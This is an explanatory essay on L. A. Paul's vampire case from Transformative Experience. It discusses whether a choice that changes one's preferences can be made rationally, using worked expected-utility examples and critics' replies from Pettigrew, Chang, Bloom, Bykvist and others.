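# L. A. Paul's Vampire Case: Choosing an Experience That Will Change What You Want

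## What is the vampire case, and what does Paul conclude from it?

The vampire case is a thought experiment about choosing a life that you cannot imagine until you are living it. L. A. Paul, a philosopher now at Yale University, opened her book *Transformative Experience* (Oxford University Press, 2014) with it. It belongs mainly to decision theory, the study of how a rational person should choose when she is unsure what will follow. Paul holds that many of the largest choices people make, such as whether to have a first child, have the same structure as the choice to become a vampire, and that the usual way of making such choices doesn't work for them. Her work combines the concerns of two earlier philosophers, both mentioned in Rebecca Chan's (2023) Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Transformative Experience*. David Lewis wrote about what only experience can teach, and Edna Ullmann-Margalit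 argued in 2006 that big decisions fall outside the ordinary standards of rationality because they change the person who makes them.

### The offer

In *Becoming a Vampire*, the book's first chapter, Paul (2014) asks you to suppose that one painless bite would make you a vampire for good. You would gain new senses, great strength and speed, and the ability to look splendid in any clothes. You would also have to drink blood and keep out of the sun. Your friends, whose interests and lives used to resemble yours, have all accepted and are delighted. They assure you that modern vampires live on the blood of cows and chickens. "I'd never go back, even if I could," they say. But they give up on describing their new life, because a mere human could not understand it. If you decline, nobody will ask you again.

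The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg suggested the vampire example, and Paul thanks him in the chapter's first footnote. In the story, the change is permanent, so you cannot try it for a week, and the offer comes only once, so you cannot wait for better information. You cannot dismiss your friends as people who always had odd tastes, but their praise is hard to rely on because they now judge as vampires. In a later retelling, *Précis of “Transformative Experience”*, Paul (2019) has Dracula demand an answer at midnight and raises the suspicion that his bite has twisted the desires of everyone who recommends it.

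### What a rational choice requires

Suppose you are deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Carrying it is a mild nuisance in any weather, and you give that outcome a utility (a number for how much you value it) of 6. Walking dry with free hands is worth 10 to you, and a soaking is worth 0. Your credence that it will rain, meaning your degree of belief expressed as a probability, is 0.3. Leaving the umbrella at home then has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, which beats 6, so you leave it. If your credence in rain were 0.5, the sum would come to 5 and you should take it. For any act A,

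EU(A) = Σ P(s) × U(A, s)

where s runs over the possible states of the world, P(s) is your credence in each, and U(A, s) is the utility of doing A in that state. The rational act is the one with the highest total. Paul adds a requirement that many decision theorists would not: as Krister Bykvist (2015), in his review of *Transformative Experience*, explains, she wants you to have sufficient evidence for your utilities as well as your credences. You may not just write down a number.

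Paul is interested in utilities that reflect subjective value, her term for the value to you of what it is like to live an outcome. Subjective value includes pleasure and pain, but also the beliefs, emotions and desires that make up a rich experience. A parent's night beside a sick child could presumably have high subjective value without being at all pleasant.

### Two kinds of transformation

Paul borrows a character from the philosopher Frank Jackson to explain why subjective value can be out of reach. Mary is a brilliant scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room. She knows everything about how eyes and brains process colour. New Hampshire Public Radio (2013), in a piece on Paul's work, said Jackson is willing to grant her all the knowledge of a "complete" science. Then she sees something red and learns what it is like to see red. Jackson used Mary to attack physicalism,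 the view that everything is physical, and philosophers still argue over whether he succeeded. Paul stays out of that dispute, since she needs only the point that experience sometimes teaches what no description can. An experience is epistemically transformative when it teaches you what it is like to have it, and you could not have learned this any other way.

Paul's everyday example is durian, a Southeast Asian fruit. Some people call it the king of fruits, and others compare eating it to eating vanilla ice cream by a sewer. Suppose you are in Thailand, choosing between durian and pineapple for breakfast, and you have eaten only pineapple. You know how much you like pineapple but not how much you would like durian, so you cannot choose by which taste you prefer. The choice hardly matters, so Paul is happy for you to flip a coin.

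A personally transformative experience substantially changes your core preferences or your sense of who you are, which tasting durian does not. Paul reserves the term "transformative experience" for experiences that are both epistemically and personally transformative. In her account, the personal change usually comes from the new knowledge. You discover what the life is like, and what you care about shifts as a result.

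### The argument

Applied to the vampire's offer, Paul's reasoning goes like this:

1. You want to choose by comparing what your life would be like as a vampire with what it would be like as a human.
2. You judge what a future life would be like, and so its subjective value, by imagining yourself living it, which means drawing on experiences you have already had.
3. Vampire experience is radically unlike anything you have had, so you cannot imagine that life.
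4. You therefore have no well-founded subjective value to assign to it.
5. The calculation of expected utility needs that value. Without it you cannot compare accepting with refusing, and so you cannot choose rationally on the basis you wanted to use.

This tells against caution as much as enthusiasm. In *Vampires and life decisions*, a short piece for Oxford University Press, Paul points out that you cannot rationally stay human on this basis either, because you have no idea what you would be missing. The predicament also differs from not knowing whether it will rain. With the umbrella you lacked a fact about the weather but knew how much you would mind getting wet, whereas here one of the utilities is itself missing. (Richard Pettigrew's reply is to treat the missing utility as one more uncertain fact about the world.)

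Even if you could preview life as a vampire, you would face a second difficulty, because becoming one changes the preferences by which you would judge that life. You might rate it at 2 out of 10 today and at 9 after the bite, and it is not obvious which rating should guide you. Paul calls the problem "doubly serious", since your ignorance of the experience also keeps you from predicting how your preferences will change. The change in preferences also affects the friends' testimony. Paul (2019), in *Reply to Symposiasts*, observes that people seem content after a frontal lobotomy, and that nobody thinks this a good reason to have one. If the bite itself makes vampires content, their happiness does not show that you, as you are now, should want to become one.

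Paul claims less than readers might assume. She accepts that friends and scientists can tell you useful things and that you should listen to them. But she argues that what they can tell you is incomplete, and that letting them decide for you would sacrifice authenticity, which for her means choosing from your own first-person assessment of the life you would lead. She also accepts that you can choose rationally on other grounds, such as refusing the bite because you think vampirism is deeply immoral. She sets such grounds aside because, in her view, people in affluent Western societies expect to settle personal decisions largely by asking what each future would be like for them. She also does so because the unknown subjective value might be so high or so low that it would outweigh everything you do know, as Daniel Villiger explains in the survey *Transformative Experience* (2024).

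### Why having a child is supposed to be similar

Paul (2015), in *What You Can’t Expect When You’re Expecting*, applies the argument to the decision to have a first child. People commonly decide by picturing themselves as parents. But a large part of what parenthood is like comes from loving the particular child who arrives, and Paul thinks nobody can know that attachment in advance. The attachment also tends to change what the parent wants, and having a child is irreversible. She concludes that a choice based on projecting what having a child would be like for you is not rational, whether you choose to have the child or to remain childless.

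Paul finds the same structure in two other choices. A man born deaf, who has built his life within the Deaf community, considers a cochlear implant, and an adult blind from birth considers surgery that would give him sight but take away much of his hard-won skill at getting around. Each would have to give up something he knows for something he cannot yet assess, so Paul thinks it reasonable for him to want to know what the new life would be like.

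The vampire case is cleaner than real choices such as parenthood, because nobody has been partly a vampire. Many people, however, have brought up a much younger brother or sister, and the philosopher Elizabeth Harman has argued that this gives them some evidence of what parenthood is like. According to Chan, Paul replies that such a person may already have undergone the relevant transformation, in which case parenthood would not be transformative for her. This reply saves the definition, but it means that knowing a choice is about parenthood isn't enough to tell whether the argument applies, and it leaves uncertain how many real choices the argument covers.

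### Choosing to discover

Paul proposes that you ask whether you want to discover what being a vampire is like and who you would become, rather than whether you would like being one. She says this discovery has revelatory value, which is the value of finding out what an experience is like. Since that value doesn't depend on whether the experience turns out good or bad, you can supposedly weigh it now. You accept the bite if you want the discovery, and refuse if you would rather keep the life and the cares you have.

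The proposal seems exactly right for trying durian. It is less clear whether it works for choices that affect the rest of a life, and it has won few supporters.

One trouble is that Paul's case for setting other values aside can be turned against her own solution. If unknown subjective value might swamp your moral reasons, it might swamp your curiosity too, and as Villiger notes, she has given no reason why revelatory value should be exempt. Antti Kauppinen (2015), in *What’s So Great About Experience?*, puts illustrative numbers on the choice to have a child. He lets the discovery of what parenthood is like be worth 10 units, and the discovery of what a childless life is like be worth 5. Whichever you choose, you gain one and lose the other. Adding his figures for the life itself gives these totals:

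| Option | Revelation | The life itself | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have a child | 10 − 5 = 5 | −100 to 100 | −95 to 105 |
| Remain childless | 5 − 10 = −5 | 20 to 60 | 15 to 55 |

Revelation favours having a child by 10 units, while the value of life as a parent could fall anywhere in a range of 200. Kauppinen arguably counts each discovery twice, once as a gain and once as a loss, but correcting that would make revelation matter less and so strengthen his point. He argues that choosing on revelatory value alone ignores most of what is at stake, like becoming a vampire because you enjoy staying out all night. He adds that Paul told him in correspondence that she does not fully endorse the view that revelatory value is enough.

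A deeper worry is what kind of value revelatory value is. Bykvist (2019) presses it hardest, in *Paul’s Reconfiguration of Decision-Problems in the Light of Transformative Experiences*. If revelatory value lies in how the discovery feels, you cannot know it before you make the discovery, and the original problem returns. Bykvist remarks that coming to know the taste of Vegemite felt quite different from coming to know what it is like to be a parent. Paul could answer that discoveries resemble one another in the respects that matter. But one could then say the same of the experiences themselves, and estimate what parenthood is like from earlier experience of love, devotion and lack of sleep. Paul makes a similar move herself in the book's Afterword.

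Alternatively, revelatory value might have nothing to do with feeling, and you might simply be curious about the experience. This fits the way people talk about durian much better. But it is no longer subjective value in Paul's sense, and it joins morality and prudence among the considerations she thought insufficient. This reading seems closer to common sense than the other, since curiosity is a good reason for doing some things, but if it is right, the decision never needed to be recast.

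The proposal also doesn't help much when both options are transformative. If you must choose between becoming a parent and joining a war, either would bring a revelation, and to rank them you would have to know which revelation is worth more. Kauppinen suspects that the problem is general. Someone who stays childless also gets a revelation, because she finds out what it is like to grow old without children, which she does not know at thirty.

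Bykvist says he is one of the people who do not care how discoveries feel, and he doubts that this makes him irrational. He also thinks that "I became a parent because I wanted to know how it felt" would usually sound frivolous and self-absorbed. His view reflects a suspicion that Paul's chooser is a "texture fetishist". Such a person could learn from a crystal ball exactly how happy, wealthy and successful she would be as a parent, and how happy her child would be, and still feel unable to judge the outcome because she did not know the exact texture of the experience.

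Paul rejects the label. She replies that moral and other objective values matter but do not settle many personal choices, and that a person who must give up one kind of life for another reasonably wants to understand what she is losing. When both options are transformative, she says that you must choose to discover one kind of life over another, which restates the problem without giving a way to rank them. She does not directly answer the objection that you can no more assess the value of a revelation in advance than the experience it reveals. Instead, she shifts the emphasis from curiosity to identity, so that the choice is about which self you want to be. This seems to justify refusing better than accepting. You know the self you would keep, and can knowingly prefer it even if you would have been happier as a vampire, but you still cannot assess the self you would gain.

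## Can you choose rationally without knowing what it is like?

Suppose for now that the bite would not change your preferences, so your only difficulty is not knowing what a vampire's life is like. Most of Paul's critics think you can still choose rationally, since people use decision theory precisely when they lack information. The dispute is over whether you can assign numerical values to an experience you cannot imagine, and where those values would come from.

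### Uncertainty about your own utilities

Paul argues that you can't calculate the expected utility of becoming a vampire because you don't know the utility of vampire life. In *Transformative experience and decision theory* (2015), Pettigrew responds by fine-graining, which means treating uncertainty about your own utilities as uncertainty about the state of the world. He imagines a coin bet in which heads wins you toast spread with Vegemite, which you have never eaten, and tails costs you £1. You don't know what heads is worth to you, but you can split it into "heads, and I like Vegemite" and "heads, and I don't", and assign a value to each.

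If u₁ to uₙ are the utility functions you might turn out to have, the formula for expected utility becomes

EU(A) = Σ P(s and uᵢ) × uᵢ(A, s)

The sum covers every pairing of a state s with a utility function uᵢ, and P(s and uᵢ) is your credence that this pairing would hold if you did A.

In an invented example, staying human is worth 60 to you, and vampire life is worth 100 if you turn out to love it and −50 if you hate it.

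| Credence that you would love it | Expected utility of the bite | Staying human | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × (−50) = 55 | 60 | Decline |
| 90% | 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × (−50) = 85 | 60 | Accept |

The two options have equal expected utility when 100p − 50(1 − p) = 60, which gives a credence p of about 73%. You can do this sum without imagining life as a vampire. Pettigrew points out that the possible utilities are only numbers, so you can list them without knowing what experience each one represents. You can then gather evidence about which one is yours, as you would for any other empirical question.

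The numbers must share a scale, however, and Paul doubts that you know how wide its range should be. Suppose your credence in loving vampire life is 70%, and you move one percentage point from hating it to the possibility that it is worth 10,000. The expected utility of the bite rises from 55 to 155.5, so a remote possibility decides the choice. Extreme outcomes cause trouble in ordinary decisions too, but there you usually have some experience to help you judge which ones to ignore.

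For many decision theorists, utilities and credences merely summarise a person's preferences, and rationality requires only that those preferences be consistent. Pettigrew notes that Paul's challenge does not affect this view. But he thinks that people who have to justify a preference appeal to how likely and how good the outcomes are, so he answers Paul without relying on this view.

### Where the credences come from

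Fine-graining depends on having well-supported credences. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, argue that you can have good evidence for such credences, using Paul's character Mary as their example. Mary, still in her black-and-white prison, reads a flyer for a funfair outside the walls. One attraction is a Mystery Closet, where customers undergo an extremely rare experience. Thousands have gone in, all of them say they greatly valued it, and entry is free. Mary has no idea what happens in the closet, but it seems obvious that she can expect to value the experience and that she should go in if she can.

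The example separates what an experience is like from how much it is worth to someone. Mary and her guard might both know the tastes of sugar and salt and still rank them differently. You can also be confident that a year of solitary confinement would be terrible without knowing what it is like. If testimony is mixed, with half of those who try durian quite liking it and half finding it slightly nauseating, Mary should have a credence of 0.5 that she would enjoy it, and whether she eats it may depend on how she feels about risk. Dougherty and colleagues add that she can watch how people behave and draw on experiences that partly resemble the new one.

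They also think that Paul's argument, if it worked, would apply to far too many decisions. When Mary escapes and someone asks her on a date, there is a small chance that saying yes will eventually make her a parent. If she cannot assign a utility to parenthood, she cannot calculate the expected utility of the date either. Paul could reply that such a remote chance hardly matters to the decision. But to judge how little it matters, Mary would need at least a rough idea of parenthood's utility, which Paul says she lacks.

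Bykvist argues that, on the most natural reading of subjective value, an experience has it for you if you care about what the experience is like. To decide whether to become a vampire, you then need to predict only which outcomes you will like and how much. You don't need to know what being a vampire is like. Paul sometimes writes as if the intensity of an experience adds to its subjective value whether or not you like it, in which case predicting your likes and dislikes would not be enough. Bykvist finds this view hard to believe, since few people think that a fruit's extreme bitterness could make the taste good for someone it disgusts. He does allow that you would have a serious problem if you had no decent evidence about how you would respond. Paul warns that social science may be too coarse to provide that evidence, and Bykvist answers that coarse evidence can be better than none.

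### Does relying on other people cost you authenticity?

Paul's deeper objection is that relying on other people's reports, even if rational, makes the choice less authentically your own. Her example is Sally, who has always believed that a child would make her happy and fulfilled. Sally decides not to have children after reading studies suggesting that she would have greater well-being without them. Paul calls this bizarre and says that Sally is giving up her autonomy for the sake of rationality.

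Pettigrew replies that Sally may be using the studies to find out about herself. He imagines a survey of a large random sample from a population you belong to, in which 70% of people place a high utility on being a parent and 30% a low one. With no other evidence, you might set your credence that your own utility is high at 70%. If you then learned that these people's utilities differ drastically from yours in every other part of life, you would discard that figure. The discovery would make no difference if you were simply deferring to the majority. Someone who obeys a moral code she does not accept calculates with the code's values, whereas you are calculating with your own, even though you are unsure what they are.

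Bykvist likewise sees nothing odd in Sally's choice if she wants to be happy. He suspects that Paul has in mind a different Sally, who has no view of her own and stays childless because a social scientist told her to. That Sally would be giving someone else control of her future.

These replies do not show that Sally's choice is authentic in Paul's sense. Villiger explains that Paul's account requires you to learn the subjective value by imagining the outcome, so even if you miraculously knew the value without imagining it, your choice would not be authentic. He tries to satisfy Paul by combining testimony with reflection on what you want now and what you have wanted in the past.

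In her 2019 reply, Paul defends the importance of imagining an experience by giving the example of a man blind from birth. You can tell him that green will be his favourite colour once he can see, but this doesn't teach him what green is like. If gaining sight will mean losing skills and straining his relationships, he may want to understand what he would get in return. This is a good reason to want more than a forecast, but a weaker reason to think that he can't choose well, or as himself, when a forecast is all he can get.

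### How far can you trust a vampire?

In *Arguing with the Vampire*, the psychologist Paul Bloom (2019) has a vampire make the case for relying on testimony. She offers to transform the narrator, who argues back with passages from L. A. Paul's book. The vampire knows him well and says he would be happy. She has talked to hundreds of other vampires, and none has any regrets.

When the narrator protests that data about other people are not data about him, the vampire asks whether Sally would refuse antibiotics because the evidence for them came from other patients. He says a weather forecast is different, because it tells you about your circumstances, not how you will react to them. The vampire replies that when she was human, glowing accounts of LSD persuaded her to try it, and bad stories about heroin put her off. She also describes a man who always orders the steak and never enjoys it. When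 his wife reminds him of this, he orders the salmon and loves it. "I think you fetishize simulation," she says. In her view, people are bad at predicting what will make them happy, so they should rely more on other people's reports when they cannot imagine an experience.

The vampire also persuades the narrator that some changes are worth making without knowing what they will be like, and he offers evidence. The economist Steven Levitt ran a website where people who were torn over a major change, such as leaving a job or a partner, flipped a virtual coin more than 20,000 times in total. People whose flip favored the change were more likely to make it, and later reported being happier, than people whose flip went against it. Since the flips were random, the result doesn't just reflect the kind of person who likes change. But these people were undecided between two human lives, which is quite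 different from the choice the vampire offers.

Paul supplies the narrator's best reason for distrusting vampires. She describes a neighbour, a vegetarian and Buddhist, who was appalled by vampires until one bit her against her will. Now she loves being a vampire. Paul takes this as a sign that the bite itself makes people love the result. That may be so, but if even the neighbour came to love it, you probably would too. If your credence that you would love it rises to 99%, then with the invented numbers the bite has an expected value of 98.5, against 60 for staying human.

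In her reply to Bloom, Paul largely accepts that you may be able to use research to predict how you are likely to respond and what you will say afterwards. She objects that the contentment of people who have changed, like that of the lobotomy patients, gives you no reason to join them. This objection is about changed preferences. She and Bloom are closer than the dialogue suggests on the narrower question of whether you can estimate how you would like an unknown life.

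### How many experiences are unknowable?

The critics so far have granted that you cannot know what the new life is like, but the philosopher Ruth Chang (2015), in *Transformative Choices*, thinks this is hardly ever true. Even Mary can know something about seeing red. She has already used her eyes on black and white, she can learn that people react to red with feelings she has had, such as excitement or boredom, and she can ask people who resemble her. Chang argues that all of these sources would fail only if an experience consisted entirely in using a basic capacity that no human has used before. By a basic capacity she means roughly one, like sight or hearing, that is not built out of others.

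Becoming a vampire plausibly passes this test. A vampire can live without sleep, for example, and nothing in human life may feel like that. Having a child doesn't pass, because it draws on many capacities that a prospective parent has used for years. Chang therefore warns against generalising from vampires to the choices people actually face.

Paul might only mean that you cannot know enough about parenthood to value it. Chang answers with a version of fine-graining, using the example of Mike May, whose sight was partly restored by an operation in 1999 after 43 years of blindness. Beforehand, he might have given a 50% chance to finding sight thrilling, 35% to finding it confusing and depressing, 10% to finding it frightening, and the rest to other reactions. He had felt all of these things before, so he could put a rough value on each. Paul admits that you can know being eaten by a shark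 would be horrible even if it has never happened to you, and sets such experiences aside. Chang objects that if you can know the value of some unfamiliar experiences, unfamiliarity cannot be what causes the problem.

Chang also thinks subjective value is a small part of what matters. May could expect sight to bring him greater independence and closer ties with his wife and children. These goods are objective in the sense that their worth does not depend on how seeing feels. He could use them to give the operation a rough overall value without knowing what sight is like.

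This is persuasive for very easy comparisons like Chang's, such as her claim that you can know that having a child will be better than being skinned alive. But a prospective parent has to compare having a child with a good childless life, and a rough valuation may not be precise enough to show which is better. Villiger also defends Paul's claim that the unknown subjective value could always outweigh the objective value you can assess. Objective value seems to help least with the vampire case. Chang suggests in a footnote that a squirrel's life is probably objectively worse than a human's, but says that the comparison is less clear for a vampire's.

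The vampire case is therefore a poor model for parenthood in at least two ways. It exaggerates how little a prospective parent knows, and it makes the testimony look better than it is, because Paul's vampires all agree while parents do not. Bloom cites a study of 22 countries in which parents were happier than childless people in Norway and Hungary but less happy in Australia, Britain and, by the largest margin, the United States. In other research, parents reported more meaning in their lives than people without children. A prospective parent has more evidence than a prospective vampire but may still end up close to the break-even point.

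### How well people forecast their feelings

If people cannot imagine what a new kind of experience will be like, they should be worse at predicting how they will feel after it than after a familiar one. Mathony and Messerli (2022), in *Transformative Experiences, Cognitive Modelling and Affective Forecasting*, looked for this effect in existing psychological studies. In a typical study, some participants predict how happy they will be after an event, such as a football match or an HIV diagnosis, and others report how happy they are afterwards. The difference between predicted and reported happiness measures how wrong the predictions were.

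Mathony and Messerli started with 84 studies from an earlier meta-analysis. They excluded unsuitable studies, including many that were about particular emotions instead of general happiness, and sorted the rest by whether the event studied was transformative in Paul's sense.

| Kind of experience | Studies | Participants | Average error (Hedges's g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative | 4 | 926 | 0.7057 |
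| Not transformative | 44 | 4,104 | 0.6969 |

Hedges's g expresses the gap in standard deviations, and by convention a value of 0.7 is a medium-sized error. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.486). Since failing to find a difference does not prove that there is none, Mathony and Messerli also ran an equivalence test. It indicated that any difference was smaller than 0.24, a threshold they took from research on the smallest effects that matter in treating patients. They conclude that the transformative nature of an experience is not what makes it hard to imagine.

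That is a strong conclusion to draw from four studies. The equivalence test seems to treat individual participants, not studies, as its data points, which probably makes the result look more precise than it is. The studies measure happiness ratings, but Paul's subjective value is supposed to include more than happiness. Mathony and Messerli also admit that they cannot tell whether participants imagined the event from the inside or reasoned from what they knew about other people. If participants reasoned from what they knew about others, the studies support Bloom more than they refute Paul.

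The result is still a challenge for Paul, because her argument depends on new experiences being a special problem, and people in these studies misjudged familiar ones just as badly. But it provides little evidence about the vampire case, because everyone in the studies was predicting a human life with human capacities, and by Chang's test those are the cases where a forecast has some basis.

### Possibilities you cannot list

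Fine-graining assumes that you can list everything that might happen, which Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson doubt. In *Transformative experience, awareness growth and the limits of rational planning* (2022), they agree with Paul that her cases involve an unusual kind of ignorance, and they call the change that ends it awareness growth. Before the experience, you don't know what all the possibilities are, let alone which one will come true. A new parent might discover a kind of exhaustion she had never conceived of, in which she can still function reasonably well. Or she might find that how much she enjoys other people's company now depends on how sociable her child is, which she had never thought might matter.

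Steele and Stefánsson add a "catch-all" to the list, standing for whatever you have failed to think of. To value it, you ask how someone would judge it who was just like you but more aware. If v₁ to v_z are the value functions you might have once your awareness has grown, the present value of an outcome O is

v(O) = Σ P(vᵢ) × vᵢ(O)

So if you think your more aware self is equally likely to value the unforeseen outcome at 150 or −50, you should value it at 50 now. The formula holds only if you expect to become more aware without changing in any way that makes you a worse judge, you expect your credences about events to stay the same, and you don't mind which of the value functions you end up with.

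In the vampire example, suppose you assign a 60% probability to loving the life, 25% to hating it and 15% to the catch-all. The possibilities you can describe contribute 0.6 × 100 + 0.25 × (−50) = 47.5. With the catch-all at 50, the total is 55 and you decline. You would accept only if the catch-all were worth more than about 83, so the decision depends on the value of something you cannot describe.

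Fine-graining still works formally despite this. Pettigrew's list contains utilities, not experiences, and you can assign a number to an outcome you can't describe. Steele and Stefánsson's formula averages the values you might come to have, weighted by your credence in each. But the evidence for those credences is weaker. Steele and Stefánsson suggest looking at people who have already had the experience, and at how similar decisions have gone before. Someone who has changed careers several times, for example, may have learned that the surprises tend to be moderately good or moderately bad. As a last resort, they would value the catch-all for its novelty alone, which is close to Paul's revelatory value.

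A prospective vampire has little evidence of either kind. No earlier decision is much like this one. Steele and Stefánsson also think you should defer only to a future self who sees more than you do and is otherwise no worse a judge, and that you must have at least some confidence that you could become such a person. You cannot check whether you could by asking your vampire friends, because they learned what vampire life is like through a change that also altered what they want.

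## If you will want different things afterwards, whose preferences count?

Suppose now that you know what vampire life is like and exactly how becoming a vampire would change what you want. Today you value vampire life at 20 and human life at 60. As a vampire you would value vampire life at 90, and if you stay human you will still value human life at 60. You have all the facts, but you still have to decide whether to count vampire life as worth 20, as you value it now, or 90, as you would value it afterwards.

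### Decisions that change the person deciding

Edna Ullmann-Margalit described this problem eight years before Paul's book. In *Big Decisions* (2006), she compares decision theory to Newtonian physics, which works for middle-sized objects but not for very small or very large ones. In a small decision, such as choosing between identical boxes of corn flakes (an example from a 2021 Oxford University Press article), there is nothing to weigh up, so you just take one. A big decision cannot be undone, and it replaces some of the core beliefs and desires you would use to judge it.

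Chang retells Ullmann-Margalit's story of a man who does not want to become the "boring type" who has children. He has a child anyway, becomes as boring as his friends who are parents, and is happy and approves of his new preferences. He chose badly by his old preferences but well by his new ones. Ullmann-Margalit thinks he had no stable set of preferences to decide by, so he could only "opt", her word for taking a leap of faith. According to Chan, she adds that a leap can still be reasonable if you make it smaller, for instance by living with someone before you marry. A would-be vampire can't do this, because the bite works immediately and permanently.

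Some conflicts between present and future preferences are easy to settle. Ulysses told his men to tie him to the mast because he knew that the Sirens' song would make him want to steer onto the rocks. Chang points out that decision theory handles this case well, since Ulysses's later preference is irrational. The preferences of a contented parent are harder to call irrational, and so are those of a vampire who enjoys the night and sees no reason to miss the sun.

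### Choosing by what you want now

The simplest answer is that you should use the preferences you have when you choose. Yoaav Isaacs defended this answer in 2020. As Villiger explains, Isaacs thinks standard decision theory has always worked this way, so changing preferences pose no special problem for it. You can still take your future self into account, since on Isaacs's view, as Randell (2023) reports in a footnote to *The Value of Risk in Transformative Experience*, your current utilities can already give due weight to your future ones. For example, you might want now to have a life that you will later be glad of.

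Chang calls this the default view and applies it to someone who dreads having a child. If she learns that people like her are often ecstatic once they become parents, she might come to prefer taking the risk, or her preference for staying childless might only weaken. If she learns instead that she would be miserable but deceive herself about it, and she hates self-deception, that preference might grow stronger. In the vampire example, if your 20 already reflects how pleased you would be afterwards, there is nothing left to calculate and you should refuse.

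But you might not care what you will want later. In a blog post, *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory II*, Pettigrew (2014) imagines that you love Disney's water parks and can pay £100 to join a 20-year waiting list for a new one. You know that you will have lost interest by then, so joining seems a plain mistake. Isaacs could say that you want to enjoy the park, so your present preferences already tell against joining. That is surely true of most people. But if someone wanted to go in 20 years whether or not she would enjoy it, Isaacs's theory would have to call her choice to join rational.

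The worry is more serious when the later preferences are respectable. Pettigrew thinks something has gone wrong if he refuses to adopt a child merely because as a parent he would have very different values. His present values are just the ones he has now, and they are not obviously better than the ones he would have as a parent.

### Combining the preferences of different selves

Pettigrew's alternative, which he proposed in 2015 and developed in his book *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), is to count the preferences you have at different times. Your local utility for an outcome is how much you value it at one time. Its global utility, which you use to make the decision, is a weighted sum of the local utilities of your past, present and future selves:

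U(O) = β₁ × u₁(O) + β₂ × u₂(O) + … + βₙ × uₙ(O)

Here u₁ to uₙ are your local utility functions at each moment of the life you would lead in outcome O, and each β is the weight you give to one of those moments. Only selves who exist in an outcome help to determine its value. The low opinion of human life you would have as a vampire therefore does not count against refusing, because if you refuse, you never become a vampire.

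We can keep the vampire example simple by leaving out your past and treating your whole future as one self. Your present self then has a weight of w, and your future self has a weight of 1 − w.

| Option | Value to you now | Value to you later | Global utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Become a vampire | 20 | 90 | 20w + 90(1 − w) = 90 − 70w |
| Stay human | 60 | 60 | 60 |

You should accept if 90 − 70w is greater than 60, which means w is below about 0.43. The bite scores 69 with a weight of 0.3, so you accept, but only 55 with equal weights, so you refuse. If you were unsure how your preferences would change, you could combine this method with fine-graining and average over the possibilities.

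### What should fix the weights?

The formula doesn't specify the weights, and Pettigrew says it does little more than let us state the philosophical questions precisely. One option is to give every year of your life the same weight. In his 2014 post, he considers a choice between a dream job abroad and a friendship that you will come to value more and more. He thinks the case for giving up the job is stronger the longer you would hold the later preference. If you expected to live for centuries as a vampire, your vampire preferences would almost entirely decide the choice. If your vampire years made up 99% of the life that counts, w would be 0.01 and the bite would score 89.3.

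You could instead give more weight to selves whose values resemble your present ones. This would allow a left-wing voter to disregard the right-wing pensioner she may become, and would keep her choices closer to her present values. But Pettigrew worries that this approach makes people parochial about whatever they now happen to value. It is also awkward for transformative choices, because the more an experience would change you, the less the changed person's opinion would count.

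The voter's case may seem convincing because she thinks her future politics would be wrong, whereas losing interest in water parks is not a mistake. In the 2014 post Pettigrew builds this difference into his method. He measures the moral value of an outcome by your present moral views, passing experiences by how you value them when you have them, and lasting attachments such as friendship by how you value them at every time from now on. This seems roughly right for the vampire case. You would let the vampire judge the new senses, but if you now think that drinking blood is wrong, knowing that you would later stop minding is no argument for the bite. The method does not settle how to treat your friendships, which both you and the vampire may care about.

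Pettigrew doubts that you can settle the weights by asking which preferences you would prefer to have. You might be fond of daylight, for example, but wish you loved the night. His reason is that these second-order preferences tend to change along with the others. He now prefers to value his friends above family, but as a parent he would prefer to value family above friends. You could appeal to third-order preferences to decide between them, but those might change too.

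You also can't use the same weight for every future self. A lobotomy might leave you valuing your life at 95, although you now value such a life at 0. If your present preferences have a weight w of 0.3, the operation scores 0.7 × 95 = 66.5, while staying as you are scores 60. Most people would want to give the lobotomised self less weight than the vampire, so they need a reason to trust the vampire's contentment more. Giving such a reason means relying on your present judgement again, as Isaacs recommends, but that judgement need not be mere attachment to your present tastes.

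### Can you compare a vampire's utilities with your own?

So far the example has assumed that 90 means the same to a vampire as it does to you. The usual way of measuring utility, devised by the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, does not guarantee this. You assign any two numbers to the best and worst outcomes, say 10 and 0. If you would be as happy with a third outcome for certain as with a 75% chance of the best and a 25% chance of the worst, the third outcome has a utility of 7.5. The numbers show how much you value one outcome relative to another, but the scale is arbitrary.

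Halving every number on the vampire's scale, so that 90 becomes 45, would not change any choice you made as a vampire. But the global utility of the bite would become 20w + 45(1 − w) = 45 − 25w, which is at most 45. Staying human is still worth 60, so it would have the higher utility at every weight. The change of units would therefore reverse the advice for anyone whose w is below 0.43.

Chan reports that Pettigrew proposes a "matching intervals" solution, which scales the different utility functions to each other. Suppose that sparing a friend a week of illness would matter just as much to you after the bite as before. If the difference it makes is 10 units on your present scale and 5 on the vampire's, you would double the vampire's numbers, and 45 becomes 90 again. You would also need an outcome that you value equally before and after, to line up the zero points. This could work well for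 a career change, which leaves most of a person's concerns unchanged. It is harder to apply to someone who becomes a vampire, because you would have to find things whose importance to you had not changed, and a more thorough transformation leaves fewer of them.

The philosopher R. A. Briggs proposed an alternative in 2015, based on prudence. On Chan's account, Briggs gives priority to the preferences you actually have at some point in your life over those you merely would have had, without favouring present preferences over future ones. The vampire's preferences are therefore actual only if you become one. This seems a sensible way to judge how well a life has gone, but while you are still deciding, which preferences will be actual depends on your choice. You also still have to compare utilities held at different times. Chan says philosophers widely agree that such comparisons are necessary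 if future preferences are to matter, though whether any of them succeeds remains an open question.

Randell objects to measuring utilities by gambles at all. Pettigrew admits people's willingness to take risks does not always match how much they want something, but he thinks the method works well enough most of the time. Randell argues that it fails for many transformative experiences because risk is part of their value. A climb on which nothing could go wrong would be a different and poorer experience, even though no mountaineer wants to lose a friend or break a limb. To measure how much you value reaching the top of Everest, you have to compare a gamble with reaching it for certain, and in Randell's view that certainty removes the risk that made it valuable.

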